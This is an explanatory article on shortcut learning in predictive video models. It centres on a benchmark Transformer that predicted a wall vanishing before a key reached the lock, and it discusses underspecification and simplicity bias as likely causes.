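# Shortcut learning in predictive video models

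## What is a predictive video model, and what counts as a shortcut?

A predictive video model is a neural network that learns to predict the later frames of a video, or an encoding of them, from the earlier frames. Nobody has to label the training videos, because the later frames provide the right answers. Cognitive scientists use these models to study how much a machine can learn about objects and agents by watching alone. Roboticists use them as a cheap substitute for the real world. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use for generating training data, planning, and evaluating policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions.

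Shortcut learning is one way these models go wrong. When something incidental accompanies an event throughout the training videos, a model can learn to rely on it instead of the event's cause, and then predict the event in scenes where it does not happen. One small frame predictor generated a wall that vanished before the key reached the lock. Robot world models often predict success for actions that fail.

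### Pixels, encodings and actions

The plainest kind of model outputs the pixels of the next frame. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained one on short animations in which simple shapes move about a grid. Their network, a Transformer (an architecture that relates the parts of its input to one another), takes in the frames so far plus one earlier clip as context, and outputs the next frame. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the mean squared error

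$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{x}_i - x_i\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the $N$ colour values that make up the real frame and $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's prediction of it. Doubling a miss quadruples its cost.

Other models never output an image. Meta's V-JEPA has two networks that train together. An encoder turns video into an encoding, a list of numbers that summarises the content, and a predictor fills in the encoding of a masked part, such as a block of the picture or all the future frames. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that training the networks together lets the encoder keep what is predictable and drop low-level detail. For example, the encoder can drop the exact flutter of leaves.

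The line between pixel prediction and encoding prediction is blurry. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026), video world models typically predict the encoding of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into fewer numbers and rebuild the image from them. A decoder then turns the predicted numbers back into a picture. V-JEPA also predicts an encoding, but its encoding has to be predictable, whereas an autoencoder's has to allow reconstruction.

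A world model is a predictive model whose predictions serve to plan for, train or evaluate an agent, and it usually takes the agent's actions as input. *ActField* (2026) gives the general form for models that work on encodings:

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = F_\theta(h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the encoding of the current camera image, $a_t$ is the action (such as a gripper movement) and $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ is the predicted encoding of the next image. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model of this type. Its developers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video, then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on a small amount of robot data. To plan, a robot can run candidate actions through the predictor and pick those whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this takes about 16 seconds per action, while planning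 with generated pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions.

Most of the best current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to predict noise instead of frames. During training, random noise corrupts a real video (or its compressed encoding) by varying amounts, and the network learns to predict that noise. Mei and colleagues give the loss as the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $x_t$ is the corrupted video and $t$ is the noise level, not a time in the video. To generate a future, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The loss is still a squared error, but the output is one sample from a range of possible futures. Different starting noise gives a different sample, whereas a network that minimises squared error on the frame itself produces only one prediction for a given input.

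### Why a low validation error is weak evidence

The training distribution is the range of situations that the training videos come from, and how often each occurs. Developers normally hold back a random share of the videos and measure the model's error on them after training. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) trained their models on 80% of the episodes and kept 20% for this validation. This catches a model that has only memorised its training videos. But the validation videos are of the same kind as the training videos, so a model that does well on them may still do badly on videos of a different kind.

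In one of the training tasks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, an agent (a moving shape) sits right beside two objects and consistently picks the same one. In a corresponding test, the objects are farther away and the agent has to travel to reach them. The validation error indicated that the models had learned the training tasks. On the test, however, the frame predictor did no better than chance, at 47.6%, and in about 70% of trials it predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The Transformer that Li and colleagues trained shows the same gap between validation and test performance. Its validation error was $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly a fifth of the $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ error from copying the previous frame, yet on one test it got only 21.4% of cases right.

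Part of the explanation is that the loss averages over every pixel of every frame, and most pixels show background that hardly changes. A model can therefore mispredict the one event that matters and still have a very low average loss.

The other part would remain even with a perfect measure. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) analyses this for a related task, predicting sound from video. Suppose each kind of event always has its own appearance in the training videos. A rule based on the event and a rule based on the appearance then give identical outputs, and so have identical error, on every training video. The same holds for every validation video from that distribution, so no amount of such held-out data can distinguish the two rules. In the paper's simulation, a model with an error of 0.0010 on familiar data had an error of 0.1816 once appearance was no longer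 tied to the event.

This depends on a nearly perfect link between appearance and event. When appearance was independent of the event in just 5% of the training examples, the error on the changed test was 0.0026. That simulation used short lists of numbers instead of images, but a similar collapse occurred with rendered video.

### The definition of a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their scheme, a shortcut works on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically. Its success on held-out data from the same distribution separates it from an overfitted rule, which fails on those data.

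In one toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by using shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or checking location. It learned to use location, and when tested with location controlled for, it did no better than random guessing.

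For video the definition needs only a small change. A shortcut is a rule for predicting later frames, or their encoding, that has low error on the training distribution because some cue goes along with the event there, and that gives the wrong future where cue and event come apart. The cue can be the following:

- **Elapsed time**, if an event always happens after about the same number of frames.
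- **Position**, if the object that matters is always in the same part of the picture.
- **Colour.** In a version of the sound experiment by Xu and colleagues, the true cause was a motion across frames and colour was the cue. The model's accuracy at identifying the motion fell from 1.00 to 0.52 when colour stopped matching.
- **The frequency of an outcome.** If nearly every recorded attempt succeeds, predicting success has low error whatever the action.

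Video prediction models can learn shortcuts too, though one might expect them to resist shortcuts better than classifiers do. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a classifier can use any single feature that separates the categories and ignore the rest of the object, whereas a frame predictor has to produce the whole picture. The predictor must therefore get shapes and colours roughly right, but it can still get the cause of an event wrong, since a wall that fades on a schedule and a wall that fades because a key has turned produce the same training frames.

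The definition also depends on someone's judgment of the correct answer, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. In a robot experiment, what happens next can be observed, but in the infant-inspired benchmarks, the designers decide what an agent ought to do. A model may therefore fail those benchmarks because its predictions don't match the designers' convention.

### Errors with other causes

Researchers often call a wrong predicted future a hallucination. Mei and colleagues use the word for physically unrealistic video, for instance when objects appear or disappear. The word describes the output without identifying its cause, and a shortcut is only one possible cause.

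Blur is a common error that can occur without a shortcut. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. We compare one pixel on each side, with value 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere. A sharp guess is right half the time and wrong at both pixels the other half, so its summed squared error averages 1. Predicting a half-transparent ball on both sides, with value 0.5 at each pixel, always gives a lower error of 0.5. More generally, Xu and colleagues use in their proof the fact that a prediction's expected squared error equals its squared distance from the average outcome plus a constant. The best prediction under this loss is therefore the average of the possible futures. Predicting encodings doesn't automatically avoid this problem, because the original JEPA predictor is also deterministic. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a variational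 version that represents several futures, though its developers have so far verified it only in theory and in toy experiments. Unlike a shortcut, this kind of blur also shows up on ordinary validation videos.

A second source of error appears when a model predicts many steps ahead. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next step, as *ActField* describes, so a ball that lands slightly too far left in the first predicted frame starts the second from the wrong place. A fairly easy way to distinguish these errors from a shortcut is to feed in the real frame at each step. This removes errors that come purely from accumulation, but a shortcut's errors remain because its rule is wrong even when the input is right.

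Finally, the input may not contain the answer. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) tested models on videos in which a screen rises, hides some objects completely and comes down again. One model received two nearby frames and predicted a frame 5 steps later. When an object impossibly appeared or vanished in plain view, the model misjudged 9% of the matched sets of videos; when this happened behind the screen, it misjudged 49%. The paper points out that the screen usually stays up for longer than 5 frames, so the model had no record of what was behind it, and guessing the most common number of objects would be sensible. Missing input cannot fully explain the errors, though, because a version that predicted 35 frames ahead, far enough to reach past many of the occlusions, still misjudged 52% of the hidden cases.

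### The violation-of-expectation test

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so developmental psychologists use looking time to find out what infants expect. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed this method, using a model's prediction error in place of looking time. Riochet and colleagues argue against using the raw error as a score because it depends on the resolution of the images, and because a model could place every object correctly and still have a large error if it got a texture wrong. Comparing a model's errors on two videos avoids much of this problem.

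1. The designers make a pair of videos that start from the same situation and end differently, one as expected and one not. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, eight introductory clips come first and show, for example, which object an agent prefers.
2. The model goes through both videos and predicts each next frame (or encoding, or action) from what came before.
3. The researchers measure the prediction error at each step and reduce it to one number per video. Gandhi and colleagues take the largest error, because the average gave consistently lower scores.
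4. The model passes the pair if the expected video has the smaller number. The score is the share of pairs it passes.

A model that picks at random passes half the pairs, so chance is 50%. A score near 50% suggests that the model's errors carry little information about which ending is expected. A score far below 50% means that the model reliably distinguishes the two endings but has a smaller error on the wrong one, so some feature of the videos must be causing the result. Luck is a poor explanation, because in the new tasks of Li and colleagues, with 1,000 episodes each, it would typically move a score by about two points.

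The design of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark makes such scores informative, because the unexpected ending usually looks more like the introductory clips than the expected one does. In the preference test, the two objects swap places, and the unexpected video shows the agent going to the old location, where the other object now stands. One model, which predicted the agent's actions instead of frames, passed only 26.3% of these pairs. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it had encoded a preferred place instead of a preferred object, which is a natural reading given how they built the pairs.

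However, a low score does not always identify the rule a model is using. Li and colleagues tested whether their model would predict that an agent searches where it last saw an object. The model scored 97.5% when the agent had watched the object move and 2.4% when it had not, because in both conditions it favoured a search at the object's actual location. They acknowledge that the model may not represent false beliefs, or may not have learned that a screen blocks an agent's view.

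High scores need careful interpretation too. The frame predictor of Gandhi and colleagues scored 99.7% when nothing stood between the agent and its goal, but 62.9% when a barrier blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. A simple rule such as "go straight to the goal" would pass the easy version. Comparing a score with the 50% expected from guessing can also mislead, because some benchmarks contain low-level differences between the two videos that are unrelated to the concept being tested. Garrido and colleagues therefore also ran untrained networks with random parameters, which averaged 58.4% on one set of videos about whether objects have support.

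## Why did a model predict that a wall would vanish before the key reached the lock?

Li and colleagues' Transformer made this mistake in a test where an agent has to carry a key to a lock before a green wall will open. The predicted frames showed the wall fading while the agent was still on its way. The test comes from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, whose designers deliberately made the test scenes different from the training scenes. In this test, the agent needs a different amount of time to reach the key than it did in training.

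### The key, the lock and the green wall

The videos show a 10 × 10 grid from above, with simple shapes for the agent, the goal object, the key and the lock. Black walls are permanent. A green wall fades gradually once the agent has put the key in the lock, and the agent waits there until the wall is gone.

An episode consists of eight introductory clips, or familiarization trials, and one test clip. In the introductory clips for this task, a green wall stands between the agent and its goal, so the agent fetches the key, opens the wall and goes to the goal. Gandhi and colleagues then pair an expected and an unexpected test clip in three ways:

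- **No barrier.** There is no green wall. The agent goes straight to the goal (expected) or goes to the key anyway (unexpected).
- **Inconsequential barrier.** There is a green wall, but it blocks nothing. The expected and unexpected actions are the same as with no barrier.
- **Blocking barrier.** The agent goes to the key in both videos. In the expected video the green wall blocks the goal, so the agent needs the key. In the unexpected video the way to the goal is open.

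The background training contains a simpler version of the task, in which the green wall encloses the agent and the key in a small part of the grid and the agent lets itself out. In the blocking-barrier test, the wall encloses the goal instead, and the agent may have to cross much of the grid to get the key. The key works the same way in both layouts, but more time passes before the wall opens in the test.

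Gandhi and colleagues provide 28,000 background episodes, 4,000 of them of this kind. All 4,000 show the expected outcome, and none shows a green wall staying up because the agent failed to use the key.

### What the Transformer receives as input

Li and colleagues trained their model on the four background tasks of the original benchmark and on twelve new ones. They sampled one frame in 25, which is roughly one per second, with at most 20 frames per clip. For the few clips longer than 500 frames, they spread the 20 frames evenly. The model then predicts a test frame as follows:

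1. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, turns each frame into a set of patches. Each patch is a list of numbers.
2. The model adds positional encodings to the patches. These are fixed patterns of sine waves that mark where in the picture a patch lies and which frame of the sequence it belongs to.
3. An encoder processes one of the eight introductory clips, picked at random, as context.
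4. A decoder combines this context with all the real test frames so far, and two final layers turn the result into the predicted image.

The positional encodings give the network the frame number, so it doesn't have to infer from the picture how much time has passed. It can then easily represent a rule such as "no green wall after the sixth frame", which needs no information about the key.

The model receives the real frames at every step, so the frame just before the prediction shows the wall intact. The early fade therefore cannot come from errors that built up over a rollout. The context clip shows a green wall that blocks the goal and opens only after the key is in the lock, so the model had an example of the right sequence in its input when it made the mistake. However, it had never trained on that layout.

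The model's low validation loss did not reveal this, because the validation episodes, like the training episodes, have the agent behind the wall, and in those episodes the wall opens early.

### How the score fell below chance

The model scored 97.9% with no barrier, 57.3% with an inconsequential barrier and 21.4% with a blocking barrier. The right prediction in the first two tests is to go straight to the goal, so the drop from 97.9% to 57.3% presumably has something to do with the green wall.

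Li and colleagues show predicted frames from one blocking-barrier episode. The model correctly predicted that the agent would approach the key, but its later frames showed the wall fading when the agent picked up the key and when the agent carried it toward the lock.

If the model's predictions didn't depend on whether the goal was blocked, it would score near 50%, because its error would be larger in the expected video about half the time. But the wall around the goal appears in the expected video, so a model that removes the wall too early makes an extra error there.

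Suppose the wall covers 4% of the picture and erasing it changes the colour values there by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting empty space where the wall still stands then gives a mean squared error of $0.04 \times 0.5^2 = 0.01$, about 18 times the model's validation loss of $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$. Now suppose the unexpected video has no green wall and the model wrongly predicts a step towards the goal instead of the key. The agent fills one cell of the grid, or 1% of the picture. The prediction is therefore wrong in two cells, where the agent is and where the model put it, giving an error of $0.02 \times 0.5^2 = 0.005$. The unexpected video has the smaller error, so the model fails the pair, even though it predicted the trip to the key correctly in the expected video and incorrectly in the unexpected one.

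These numbers are only an illustration, and other errors can also push a score below 50%. Gandhi and colleagues trained an offline reinforcement-learning model, which learns from recorded actions and rewards. It predicts actions and does not draw walls, yet it scored 37.9% on the same test. The 21.4% alone therefore does not prove an early fade.

### Is elapsed time really the cue?

Li and colleagues write that the wall fades early "likely" because the model associates fading with the number of frames that have passed, instead of with the key. Suppose that in training the key usually goes into the lock at frame 4 and the wall is gone by frame 6. If the agent in a test episode doesn't reach the lock until frame 9, a model that relies on the frame number still predicts no wall at frame 6. In the training scenes, relying on the frame number produces nearly the same frames as relying on the key,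 so the two rules have nearly the same loss.

The explanation fits both the predicted frames and the difference between training and test, but it is an inference from looking at frames. Li and colleagues measured the scores but didn't report how often the wall faded early, at which frame the fade began, or whether that frame stayed the same when the trip to the key got longer.

Other rules fit the same frames. In the published example, the wall faded when the agent picked up the key. The lock is close to the key in the training scenes, so the wall always fades soon after the pickup, and the model could be using the pickup as its cue. A model with this rule would have learned something about the key, but would still predict the fade too early whenever the lock is far away.

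An experiment could distinguish these rules by changing the timing and leaving the rest of the scene alone. The simplest version takes a training-style scene and makes the agent wait before it fetches the key. If the model relies on the frame number, it will predict the fade at the usual frame anyway. Other changes separate the pickup from the insertion:

| Change to the episode | If the cue is the frame number | If the cue is the pickup | If the cue is the key in the lock |
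|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waits 5 frames before it sets off | Fade at the usual frame | Fade 5 frames later | Fade 5 frames later |
| The agent picks up the key, then waits 5 frames | Fade at the usual frame | Fade at the usual frame | Fade 5 frames later |
| The agent never touches the key | Fade at the usual frame | No fade | No fade |
| The pictures stay the same, but every frame number is 5 higher | Fade 5 frames earlier | No change | No change |

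Shifting the frame numbers is the most specific of these tests because the pictures stay identical. Long waits are probably rare in the training videos, so an odd prediction after one might only reflect how unusual the scene is. Adding the same wait to scenes without a green wall would show how much the wait alone changes the model's predictions.

A cheaper check could use the existing test episodes, since the length of the trip already varies. Let $k$ be the frame at which the key enters the lock and $f$ the frame at which the wall disappears from the predictions. Fitting

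$$f = a + bk$$

over many episodes would give a slope $b$ near 0 if the model relies on the frame number alone, and near 1 if the fade follows the key. This check would be weaker than the experiment, because on a longer trip the pickup also tends to come later. A slope near 1 would therefore not show whether the model relies on the pickup or the insertion.

### Rival explanations

Gandhi and colleagues had already found the blocking-barrier test hard for their frame predictor, Video-RNN. Its recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, condenses the introductory clips into 16 numbers. A second network predicts the next frame from only those numbers and the current frame. Video-RNN receives no frame number or earlier test frames, so it has no direct measure of how much of the test has passed. It scored 62.9% on the blocking barrier, well above the Transformer's 21.4%.

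One would expect this if the Transformer's trouble came from counting frames. But the two models also differ in architecture, training tasks and frame rate (about three frames per second for Video-RNN), so the comparison is only suggestive.

Gandhi and colleagues propose that Video-RNN follows a rule unrelated to time, that the agent goes directly to the goal. They trace this to the training data, in which far fewer frames show the agent moving to the key or the lock than show the wall disappearing or the agent walking to the goal. Getting the key and lock steps wrong therefore adds little to a model's training loss, but those steps fill much more of the video in the test.

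That account is plausible for a model that mispredicts the agent's path, but less so for the Transformer, which in the published example correctly predicted the approach to the key and mispredicted the wall. Fading walls are also not rare in the training frames. If rarity contributed to the error, the more likely reason is that few training frames showed the agent moving to the key while the wall still stood.

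Another possibility is that the models perform badly on long sequences in general. Gandhi and colleagues suggest this for the preference test, where the introductory clips last longer because the objects are farther away than in training. They think the recurrent network may have trouble extracting the agent's preference from these longer clips. The Transformer might have a similar problem, because its training clips hardly ever show a green wall still standing late in the clip. It would then predict such frames poorly without having learned a firm rule about time. In that case its errors would probably vary, with some predictions keeping the wall and others blurring it. A fade that keeps starting at the same frame number would instead point to elapsed time. Only one example has been published, which isn't enough to show which pattern the errors follow.

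Unfamiliar shapes seem to matter less. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced the agents and objects in the tests with new ones, Video-RNN's blocking-barrier score fell only from 62.9% to 59.7%. But the key-and-lock task was the hardest of the four even in familiar scenes. Video-RNN's validation error on it was $9 \times 10^{-4}$, compared with $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ on the other three.

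### Other regularities from the same training videos

The fading wall is one of several errors that researchers have traced to the background training. The recurrent models of Gandhi and colleagues predicted a move to the nearer of two objects in about 70% of preference trials. The designers had placed the objects so that the preferred one was not consistently nearer or farther, so always predicting a move to the nearer object scores about 50%.

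The direct-path rule also appeared in a test with black walls around the preferred object. Video-RNN often predicted that the agent would go to this object, although nothing could reach it. It also did not distinguish agents that had earlier taken efficient routes from those that had made pointless detours, scoring 50.1% on a test of that difference. All agents in the background training take efficient routes.

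Li and colleagues added eight tests with several interacting agents. Their Transformer scored as follows:

| Test | Ending that counts as expected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Approach: Social | An agent copies the movements of an agent that it approached before | 38.6% |
| Approach: Instrumental | The same, but the movement also leads to an object, so copying is less certain | 50.2% |
| Object Goal: Agent | A shape that moves by itself goes to its earlier target in a new place | 40.8% |
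| Object Goal: Object | A shape that a spinner pushes goes to the same place as before, whatever is there | 53.5% |
| True Belief | An agent that saw its goal move searches in the new place | 97.5% |
| False Belief | An agent that did not see its goal move searches in the old place | 2.4% |
| Helping | An agent approaches the one that helped it, not a bystander | 60.7% |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander, not the one that hindered it | 58.3% |

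The model's modest score on the hindering test may understate what it got right. In one example, it correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander, but drew the agent at the bystander's upper-right corner instead of the lower-right corner, where the agent's path would have led. Li and colleagues think the model relied too heavily on the training videos, in which the main agent always starts in the upper part of the grid in hindering tasks. This explanation is also an interpretation of predicted frames. Moving the agent's starting position in otherwise identical episodes would test it.

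The belief tests allow a firmer conclusion because their design rules out one simple habit, predicting that the agent will return to its usual room. In the introductory clips, the goal object is always in the same one of two rooms, and the agent always goes there. During the test, a second agent moves the object to the other room. A model with this habit would do well on false belief and badly on true belief. The Transformer did the reverse, so it wasn't relying on the habit. The rule "agents go to where the goal is" would produce this pattern, and it works well in the background task where an agent walks to a single object.

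No comparable explanation exists for the 38.6% and 40.8%. Both are well below chance, but Li and colleagues don't identify the cue behind them.

### Models that scored higher on the blocking barrier

Two models did much better than the Transformer on the blocking barrier, and both had help that it lacked.

| Model | What it predicts | Extra help | No barrier | Inconsequential barrier | Blocking barrier |
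|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-RNN (2021) | Next frame | None | 99.7% | 77.0% | 62.9% |
| Transformer (2024) | Next frame | None | 97.9% | 57.3% | 21.4% |
| Video transformer (2023) | Next frame and agent's next position | Agent's true position as a training target | 98.7% | 96.9% | 82.1% |
| Bayesian model (2022) | Agent's goal and actions | Exact positions of everything, and the rules of the key and lock | 98.8% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

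The video transformer in Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (2023) keeps only the three patches of each frame that changed most since the previous frame. Its training loss covers both the next frame and the agent's next position, but the test uses only the error in the agent's position. A wrongly vanishing wall therefore cannot lower the model's score directly.

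Hein and Diepold report that the model often predicted that the green wall would disappear towards the end of an episode, although the agent had not inserted the key. A model can therefore score 82.1% and still make the same kind of error as the model that scored 21.4%. The gap between the two scores is partly due to differences in what they measure. Scores also depend on how errors are combined across frames. The video transformer averaged 92.6% over the three key-and-lock tests when scored by the mean error per video, but 84.7% when scored by the largest error.

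Hein and Diepold suggest instead that the model may have linked the wall's disappearance to the agent's last step, because in training the wall has always gone by the time the agent reaches the goal. Besides inspecting frames, they removed patches of the input one at a time and measured how the prediction error changed. The patches with the largest effect were usually the agent's first and last steps, which is evidence that those steps matter to the prediction. But the error covers the whole picture, so the test doesn't show whether they matter to the prediction of the wall in particular. It also doesn't show whether the model relies on the agent's last step or on the time at which that step occurs.

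The model also mispredicted the agent's first step. In 47% of cases, it at least partly predicted that the agent would step onto the key immediately, even though the key was usually far away. In the training scenes, the key is always right next to the agent.

Hein and Diepold also trained linear models to read the positions of the agent, key, lock and goal from the network's internal activations. These models recovered the positions of the key and lock well from the later layers. The network therefore encoded where the key was, but its prediction of the wall apparently did not depend on that information in the right way.

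The Bayesian model is of a different type altogether. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote the rules of the grid world into it by hand. It assumes that an agent has a goal and plans a route to it, and it works out from the introductory clips which goals the agent prefers and how efficiently it moves. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

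$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with action $a$, and $\beta$ is the agent's efficiency. With $\beta = 0$ the agent moves at random, and a higher $\beta$ makes costly detours less likely.

When a green wall blocks the goal, the shortest route goes through the key and the lock, so the model predicts a walk to the key. When the way is open, each step directly away from the goal makes the whole route 2 units longer than a step towards it would. At $\beta = 0.8$, the highest value in the model's range, a step away is $e^{-1.6} \approx 0.2$ times as likely as a step towards the goal. For five such steps in a row, the ratio falls to about 0.0003. The model therefore rates the unneeded trip to the key as very surprising and passes the pair.

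Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model could hardly have made the Transformer's mistake. They gave it exact positions from the data files that accompany the videos, so it never had to interpret an image. They also programmed in the rule that the wall disappears as soon as the key is in the lock, and removed the frames in which the wall gradually fades. They tuned the final judgment of surprise on 220 artificial episodes that resembled the tests and included implausible behaviour, which the benchmark's own training set lacks. The 99.7% result shows that the test has a clear solution for a model that already contains the rule about the key, but it is not evidence that a model could learn this rule from the training videos.

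There is also no infant result to compare with the model's prediction. Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, showed 11-month-olds the no-barrier and inconsequential-barrier videos, but not the blocking-barrier pair. Across 48 sessions, the infants looked about equally long whether the agent went to the goal or made a needless trip to the key. Stojnic and colleagues suggest that the workings of the key may have been too unfamiliar or too hard to make out. The early fade is still an error, because the animation determines when the wall opens, regardless of what infants expect.

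All of these models are small. The video transformer has about 770,000 parameters and learned only from grid animations, as did the frame predictors of Gandhi and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced another small network, which represents the scene as a graph of connected elements and uses a Transformer for the introductory clips. It set new best results on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks, and Bortoletto and colleagues say that it models blocking barriers better than existing models did. Brief searches found no later results on the eight tests that Li and colleagues added in 2024, so it remains unknown how a current large video model would do on them.

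## Why would training favour elapsed time over the real cause?

If the key always enters the lock and the wall always disappears at frame 6, a rule based on the frame number has the same loss as a rule based on the key, as with the event and appearance rules in the sound experiment. Which rule a network learns then depends on its architecture, on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and on how easily the network can extract each cue from its input.

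### Rules that agree on every training video

If two rules make the same predictions on every training video, they get the same score under any loss that depends only on the prediction and the true frame. Training for longer doesn't change this, and neither does adding any number of videos in which the wall and the key keep the same timing.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous, and their judgment may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink.

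The wall videos are underspecified in this sense, because the key fully determines when the wall opens and adding the frame number doesn't improve accuracy. If the lock were outside the picture, the frame number might be the best cue left, and a model would then need it to reach the lowest loss.

One would expect every training run to learn a shortcut that improves accuracy, but different runs may learn different rules if the rules are equally accurate. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters. The models did about equally well on held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If the wall predictor were trained from several seeds and faded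 the wall early in every run, something other than chance would be favouring the early fade.

The architecture could produce such a consistent preference. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented the location shortcut in their example with stars and moons. They also list the training data, the loss and the optimiser as influences on what a network learns. Large learning rates, for instance, favour simple patterns that many examples share. In the wall experiment, the Transformer's positional encodings may have favoured elapsed time.

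### A worked example

In this invented example, the wall disappears during training at frame 5, 6 or 7, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and always when the key enters the lock. The wall has the value 1 while it stands and 0 once it is gone. In the frame before the key enters, the key is one step from the lock, so a predictor that uses the key's position has an error of 0.

The clock predictor uses only the frame number and whether the wall was still standing in the true previous frame. Its best prediction under squared error is the probability that the wall is still there.

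1. **Frame 5.** The wall still stands in 75% of episodes, so the best prediction is 0.75. The expected squared error is $0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75^2 = 0.1875$.
2. **Frame 6.** If the wall stood at frame 5, it disappears now with probability $0.5/0.75 = 2/3$. The best prediction is 1/3, with an expected error of $1/3 \times 2/3 = 0.222$. This situation arises in 75% of episodes, so it adds $0.75 \times 0.222 = 0.167$.
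3. **Frame 7.** Any wall that is still standing disappears now. The clock predictor is right, and it is also right in all other frames.

The total is $0.1875 + 0.167 = 0.354$ per episode. If the wall always disappeared at frame 6, the clock predictor would also have an error of 0.

Now take a test episode in which the wall disappears at frame 10. The wall stands in frames 5 to 9, where the clock predictor outputs 0.75, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0. Its error is

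$$(1-0.75)^2 + (1-\tfrac{1}{3})^2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.507.$$

This assumes that the predictor keeps predicting "gone" after frame 7. The training videos never show a wall standing that late, so they don't determine what a network would do in that case. If it started copying the previous frame at frame 8, it would be right at frames 8 and 9 and wrong at frame 10, for a total of 2.507.

The training error of 0.354 looks like a good reason to give up the clock, but the loss averages over the whole video. If the wall covers 2% of the picture and the video has 20 frames, the gap between the two rules is

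$$0.354 \times \frac{0.02}{20} \approx 0.00035$$

per pixel and frame. For comparison, the real Transformer still had a validation error of 0.00055 after training. The gap would be smaller still if the wall had a colour closer to the background. A colour difference of 0.5 instead of 1 would divide it by four.

A model that relies on elapsed time predicts less accurately when the timing varies more. The table adds a case in which the wall is equally likely to disappear at any frame from 3 to 12.

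| When the wall disappears in training | Clock's training error per episode | The same error per pixel and frame | Clock's error if the wall disappears at frame 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at frame 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| At frame 5, 6 or 7 | 0.354 | 0.00035 | 3.507 |
| At any frame from 3 to 12 | 0.707 | 0.00071 | 0.633 |

In the last case, a network that relied on the clock would do much less damage, because its training data would have included walls that stay up for a long time. But varying the timing can raise the error of a clock rule only up to a limit. A model that copies the previous frame is wrong only in the one frame where the wall disappears, so its error is 1 per episode, and the best clock rule never does worse. However much the timing varies, using the key can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.001 per pixel and frame in this example. To strengthen the training signal further,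 a developer would have to make the event bigger or give those pixels more weight in the loss.

A network can also mix the two rules. Suppose it gives weight $w$ to the clock's prediction and $1-w$ to the key's. The key's prediction is always right in training, so the mixture has an error of $0.354\,w^2$. Reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.3 removes 91% of the error, so reducing it further to 0 gains little. A model could therefore mostly follow the key and still show a faint early fade.

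### Simple cues and available cues

When two cues predict equally well, networks tend to learn the simpler one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two categories needs. A cue that separates the categories with a single threshold needs one piece, while a cue whose values alternate between the categories in five bands needs four.

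Researchers gave networks data in which every cue on its own identified the category perfectly. To find out which cues a trained network relied on, they shuffled the values of some cues across examples. Shuffling the simplest cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, whereas shuffling all the others had no effect. This held even with 249 complex cues and a single simple one. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

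The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when a complex one is more accurate. In another experiment, the simple cue identified the category only 95% of the time, while each complex cue was always right. The networks still used the simple cue and got about 95% of test examples right. Combining several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem, because none of them used the complex cues.

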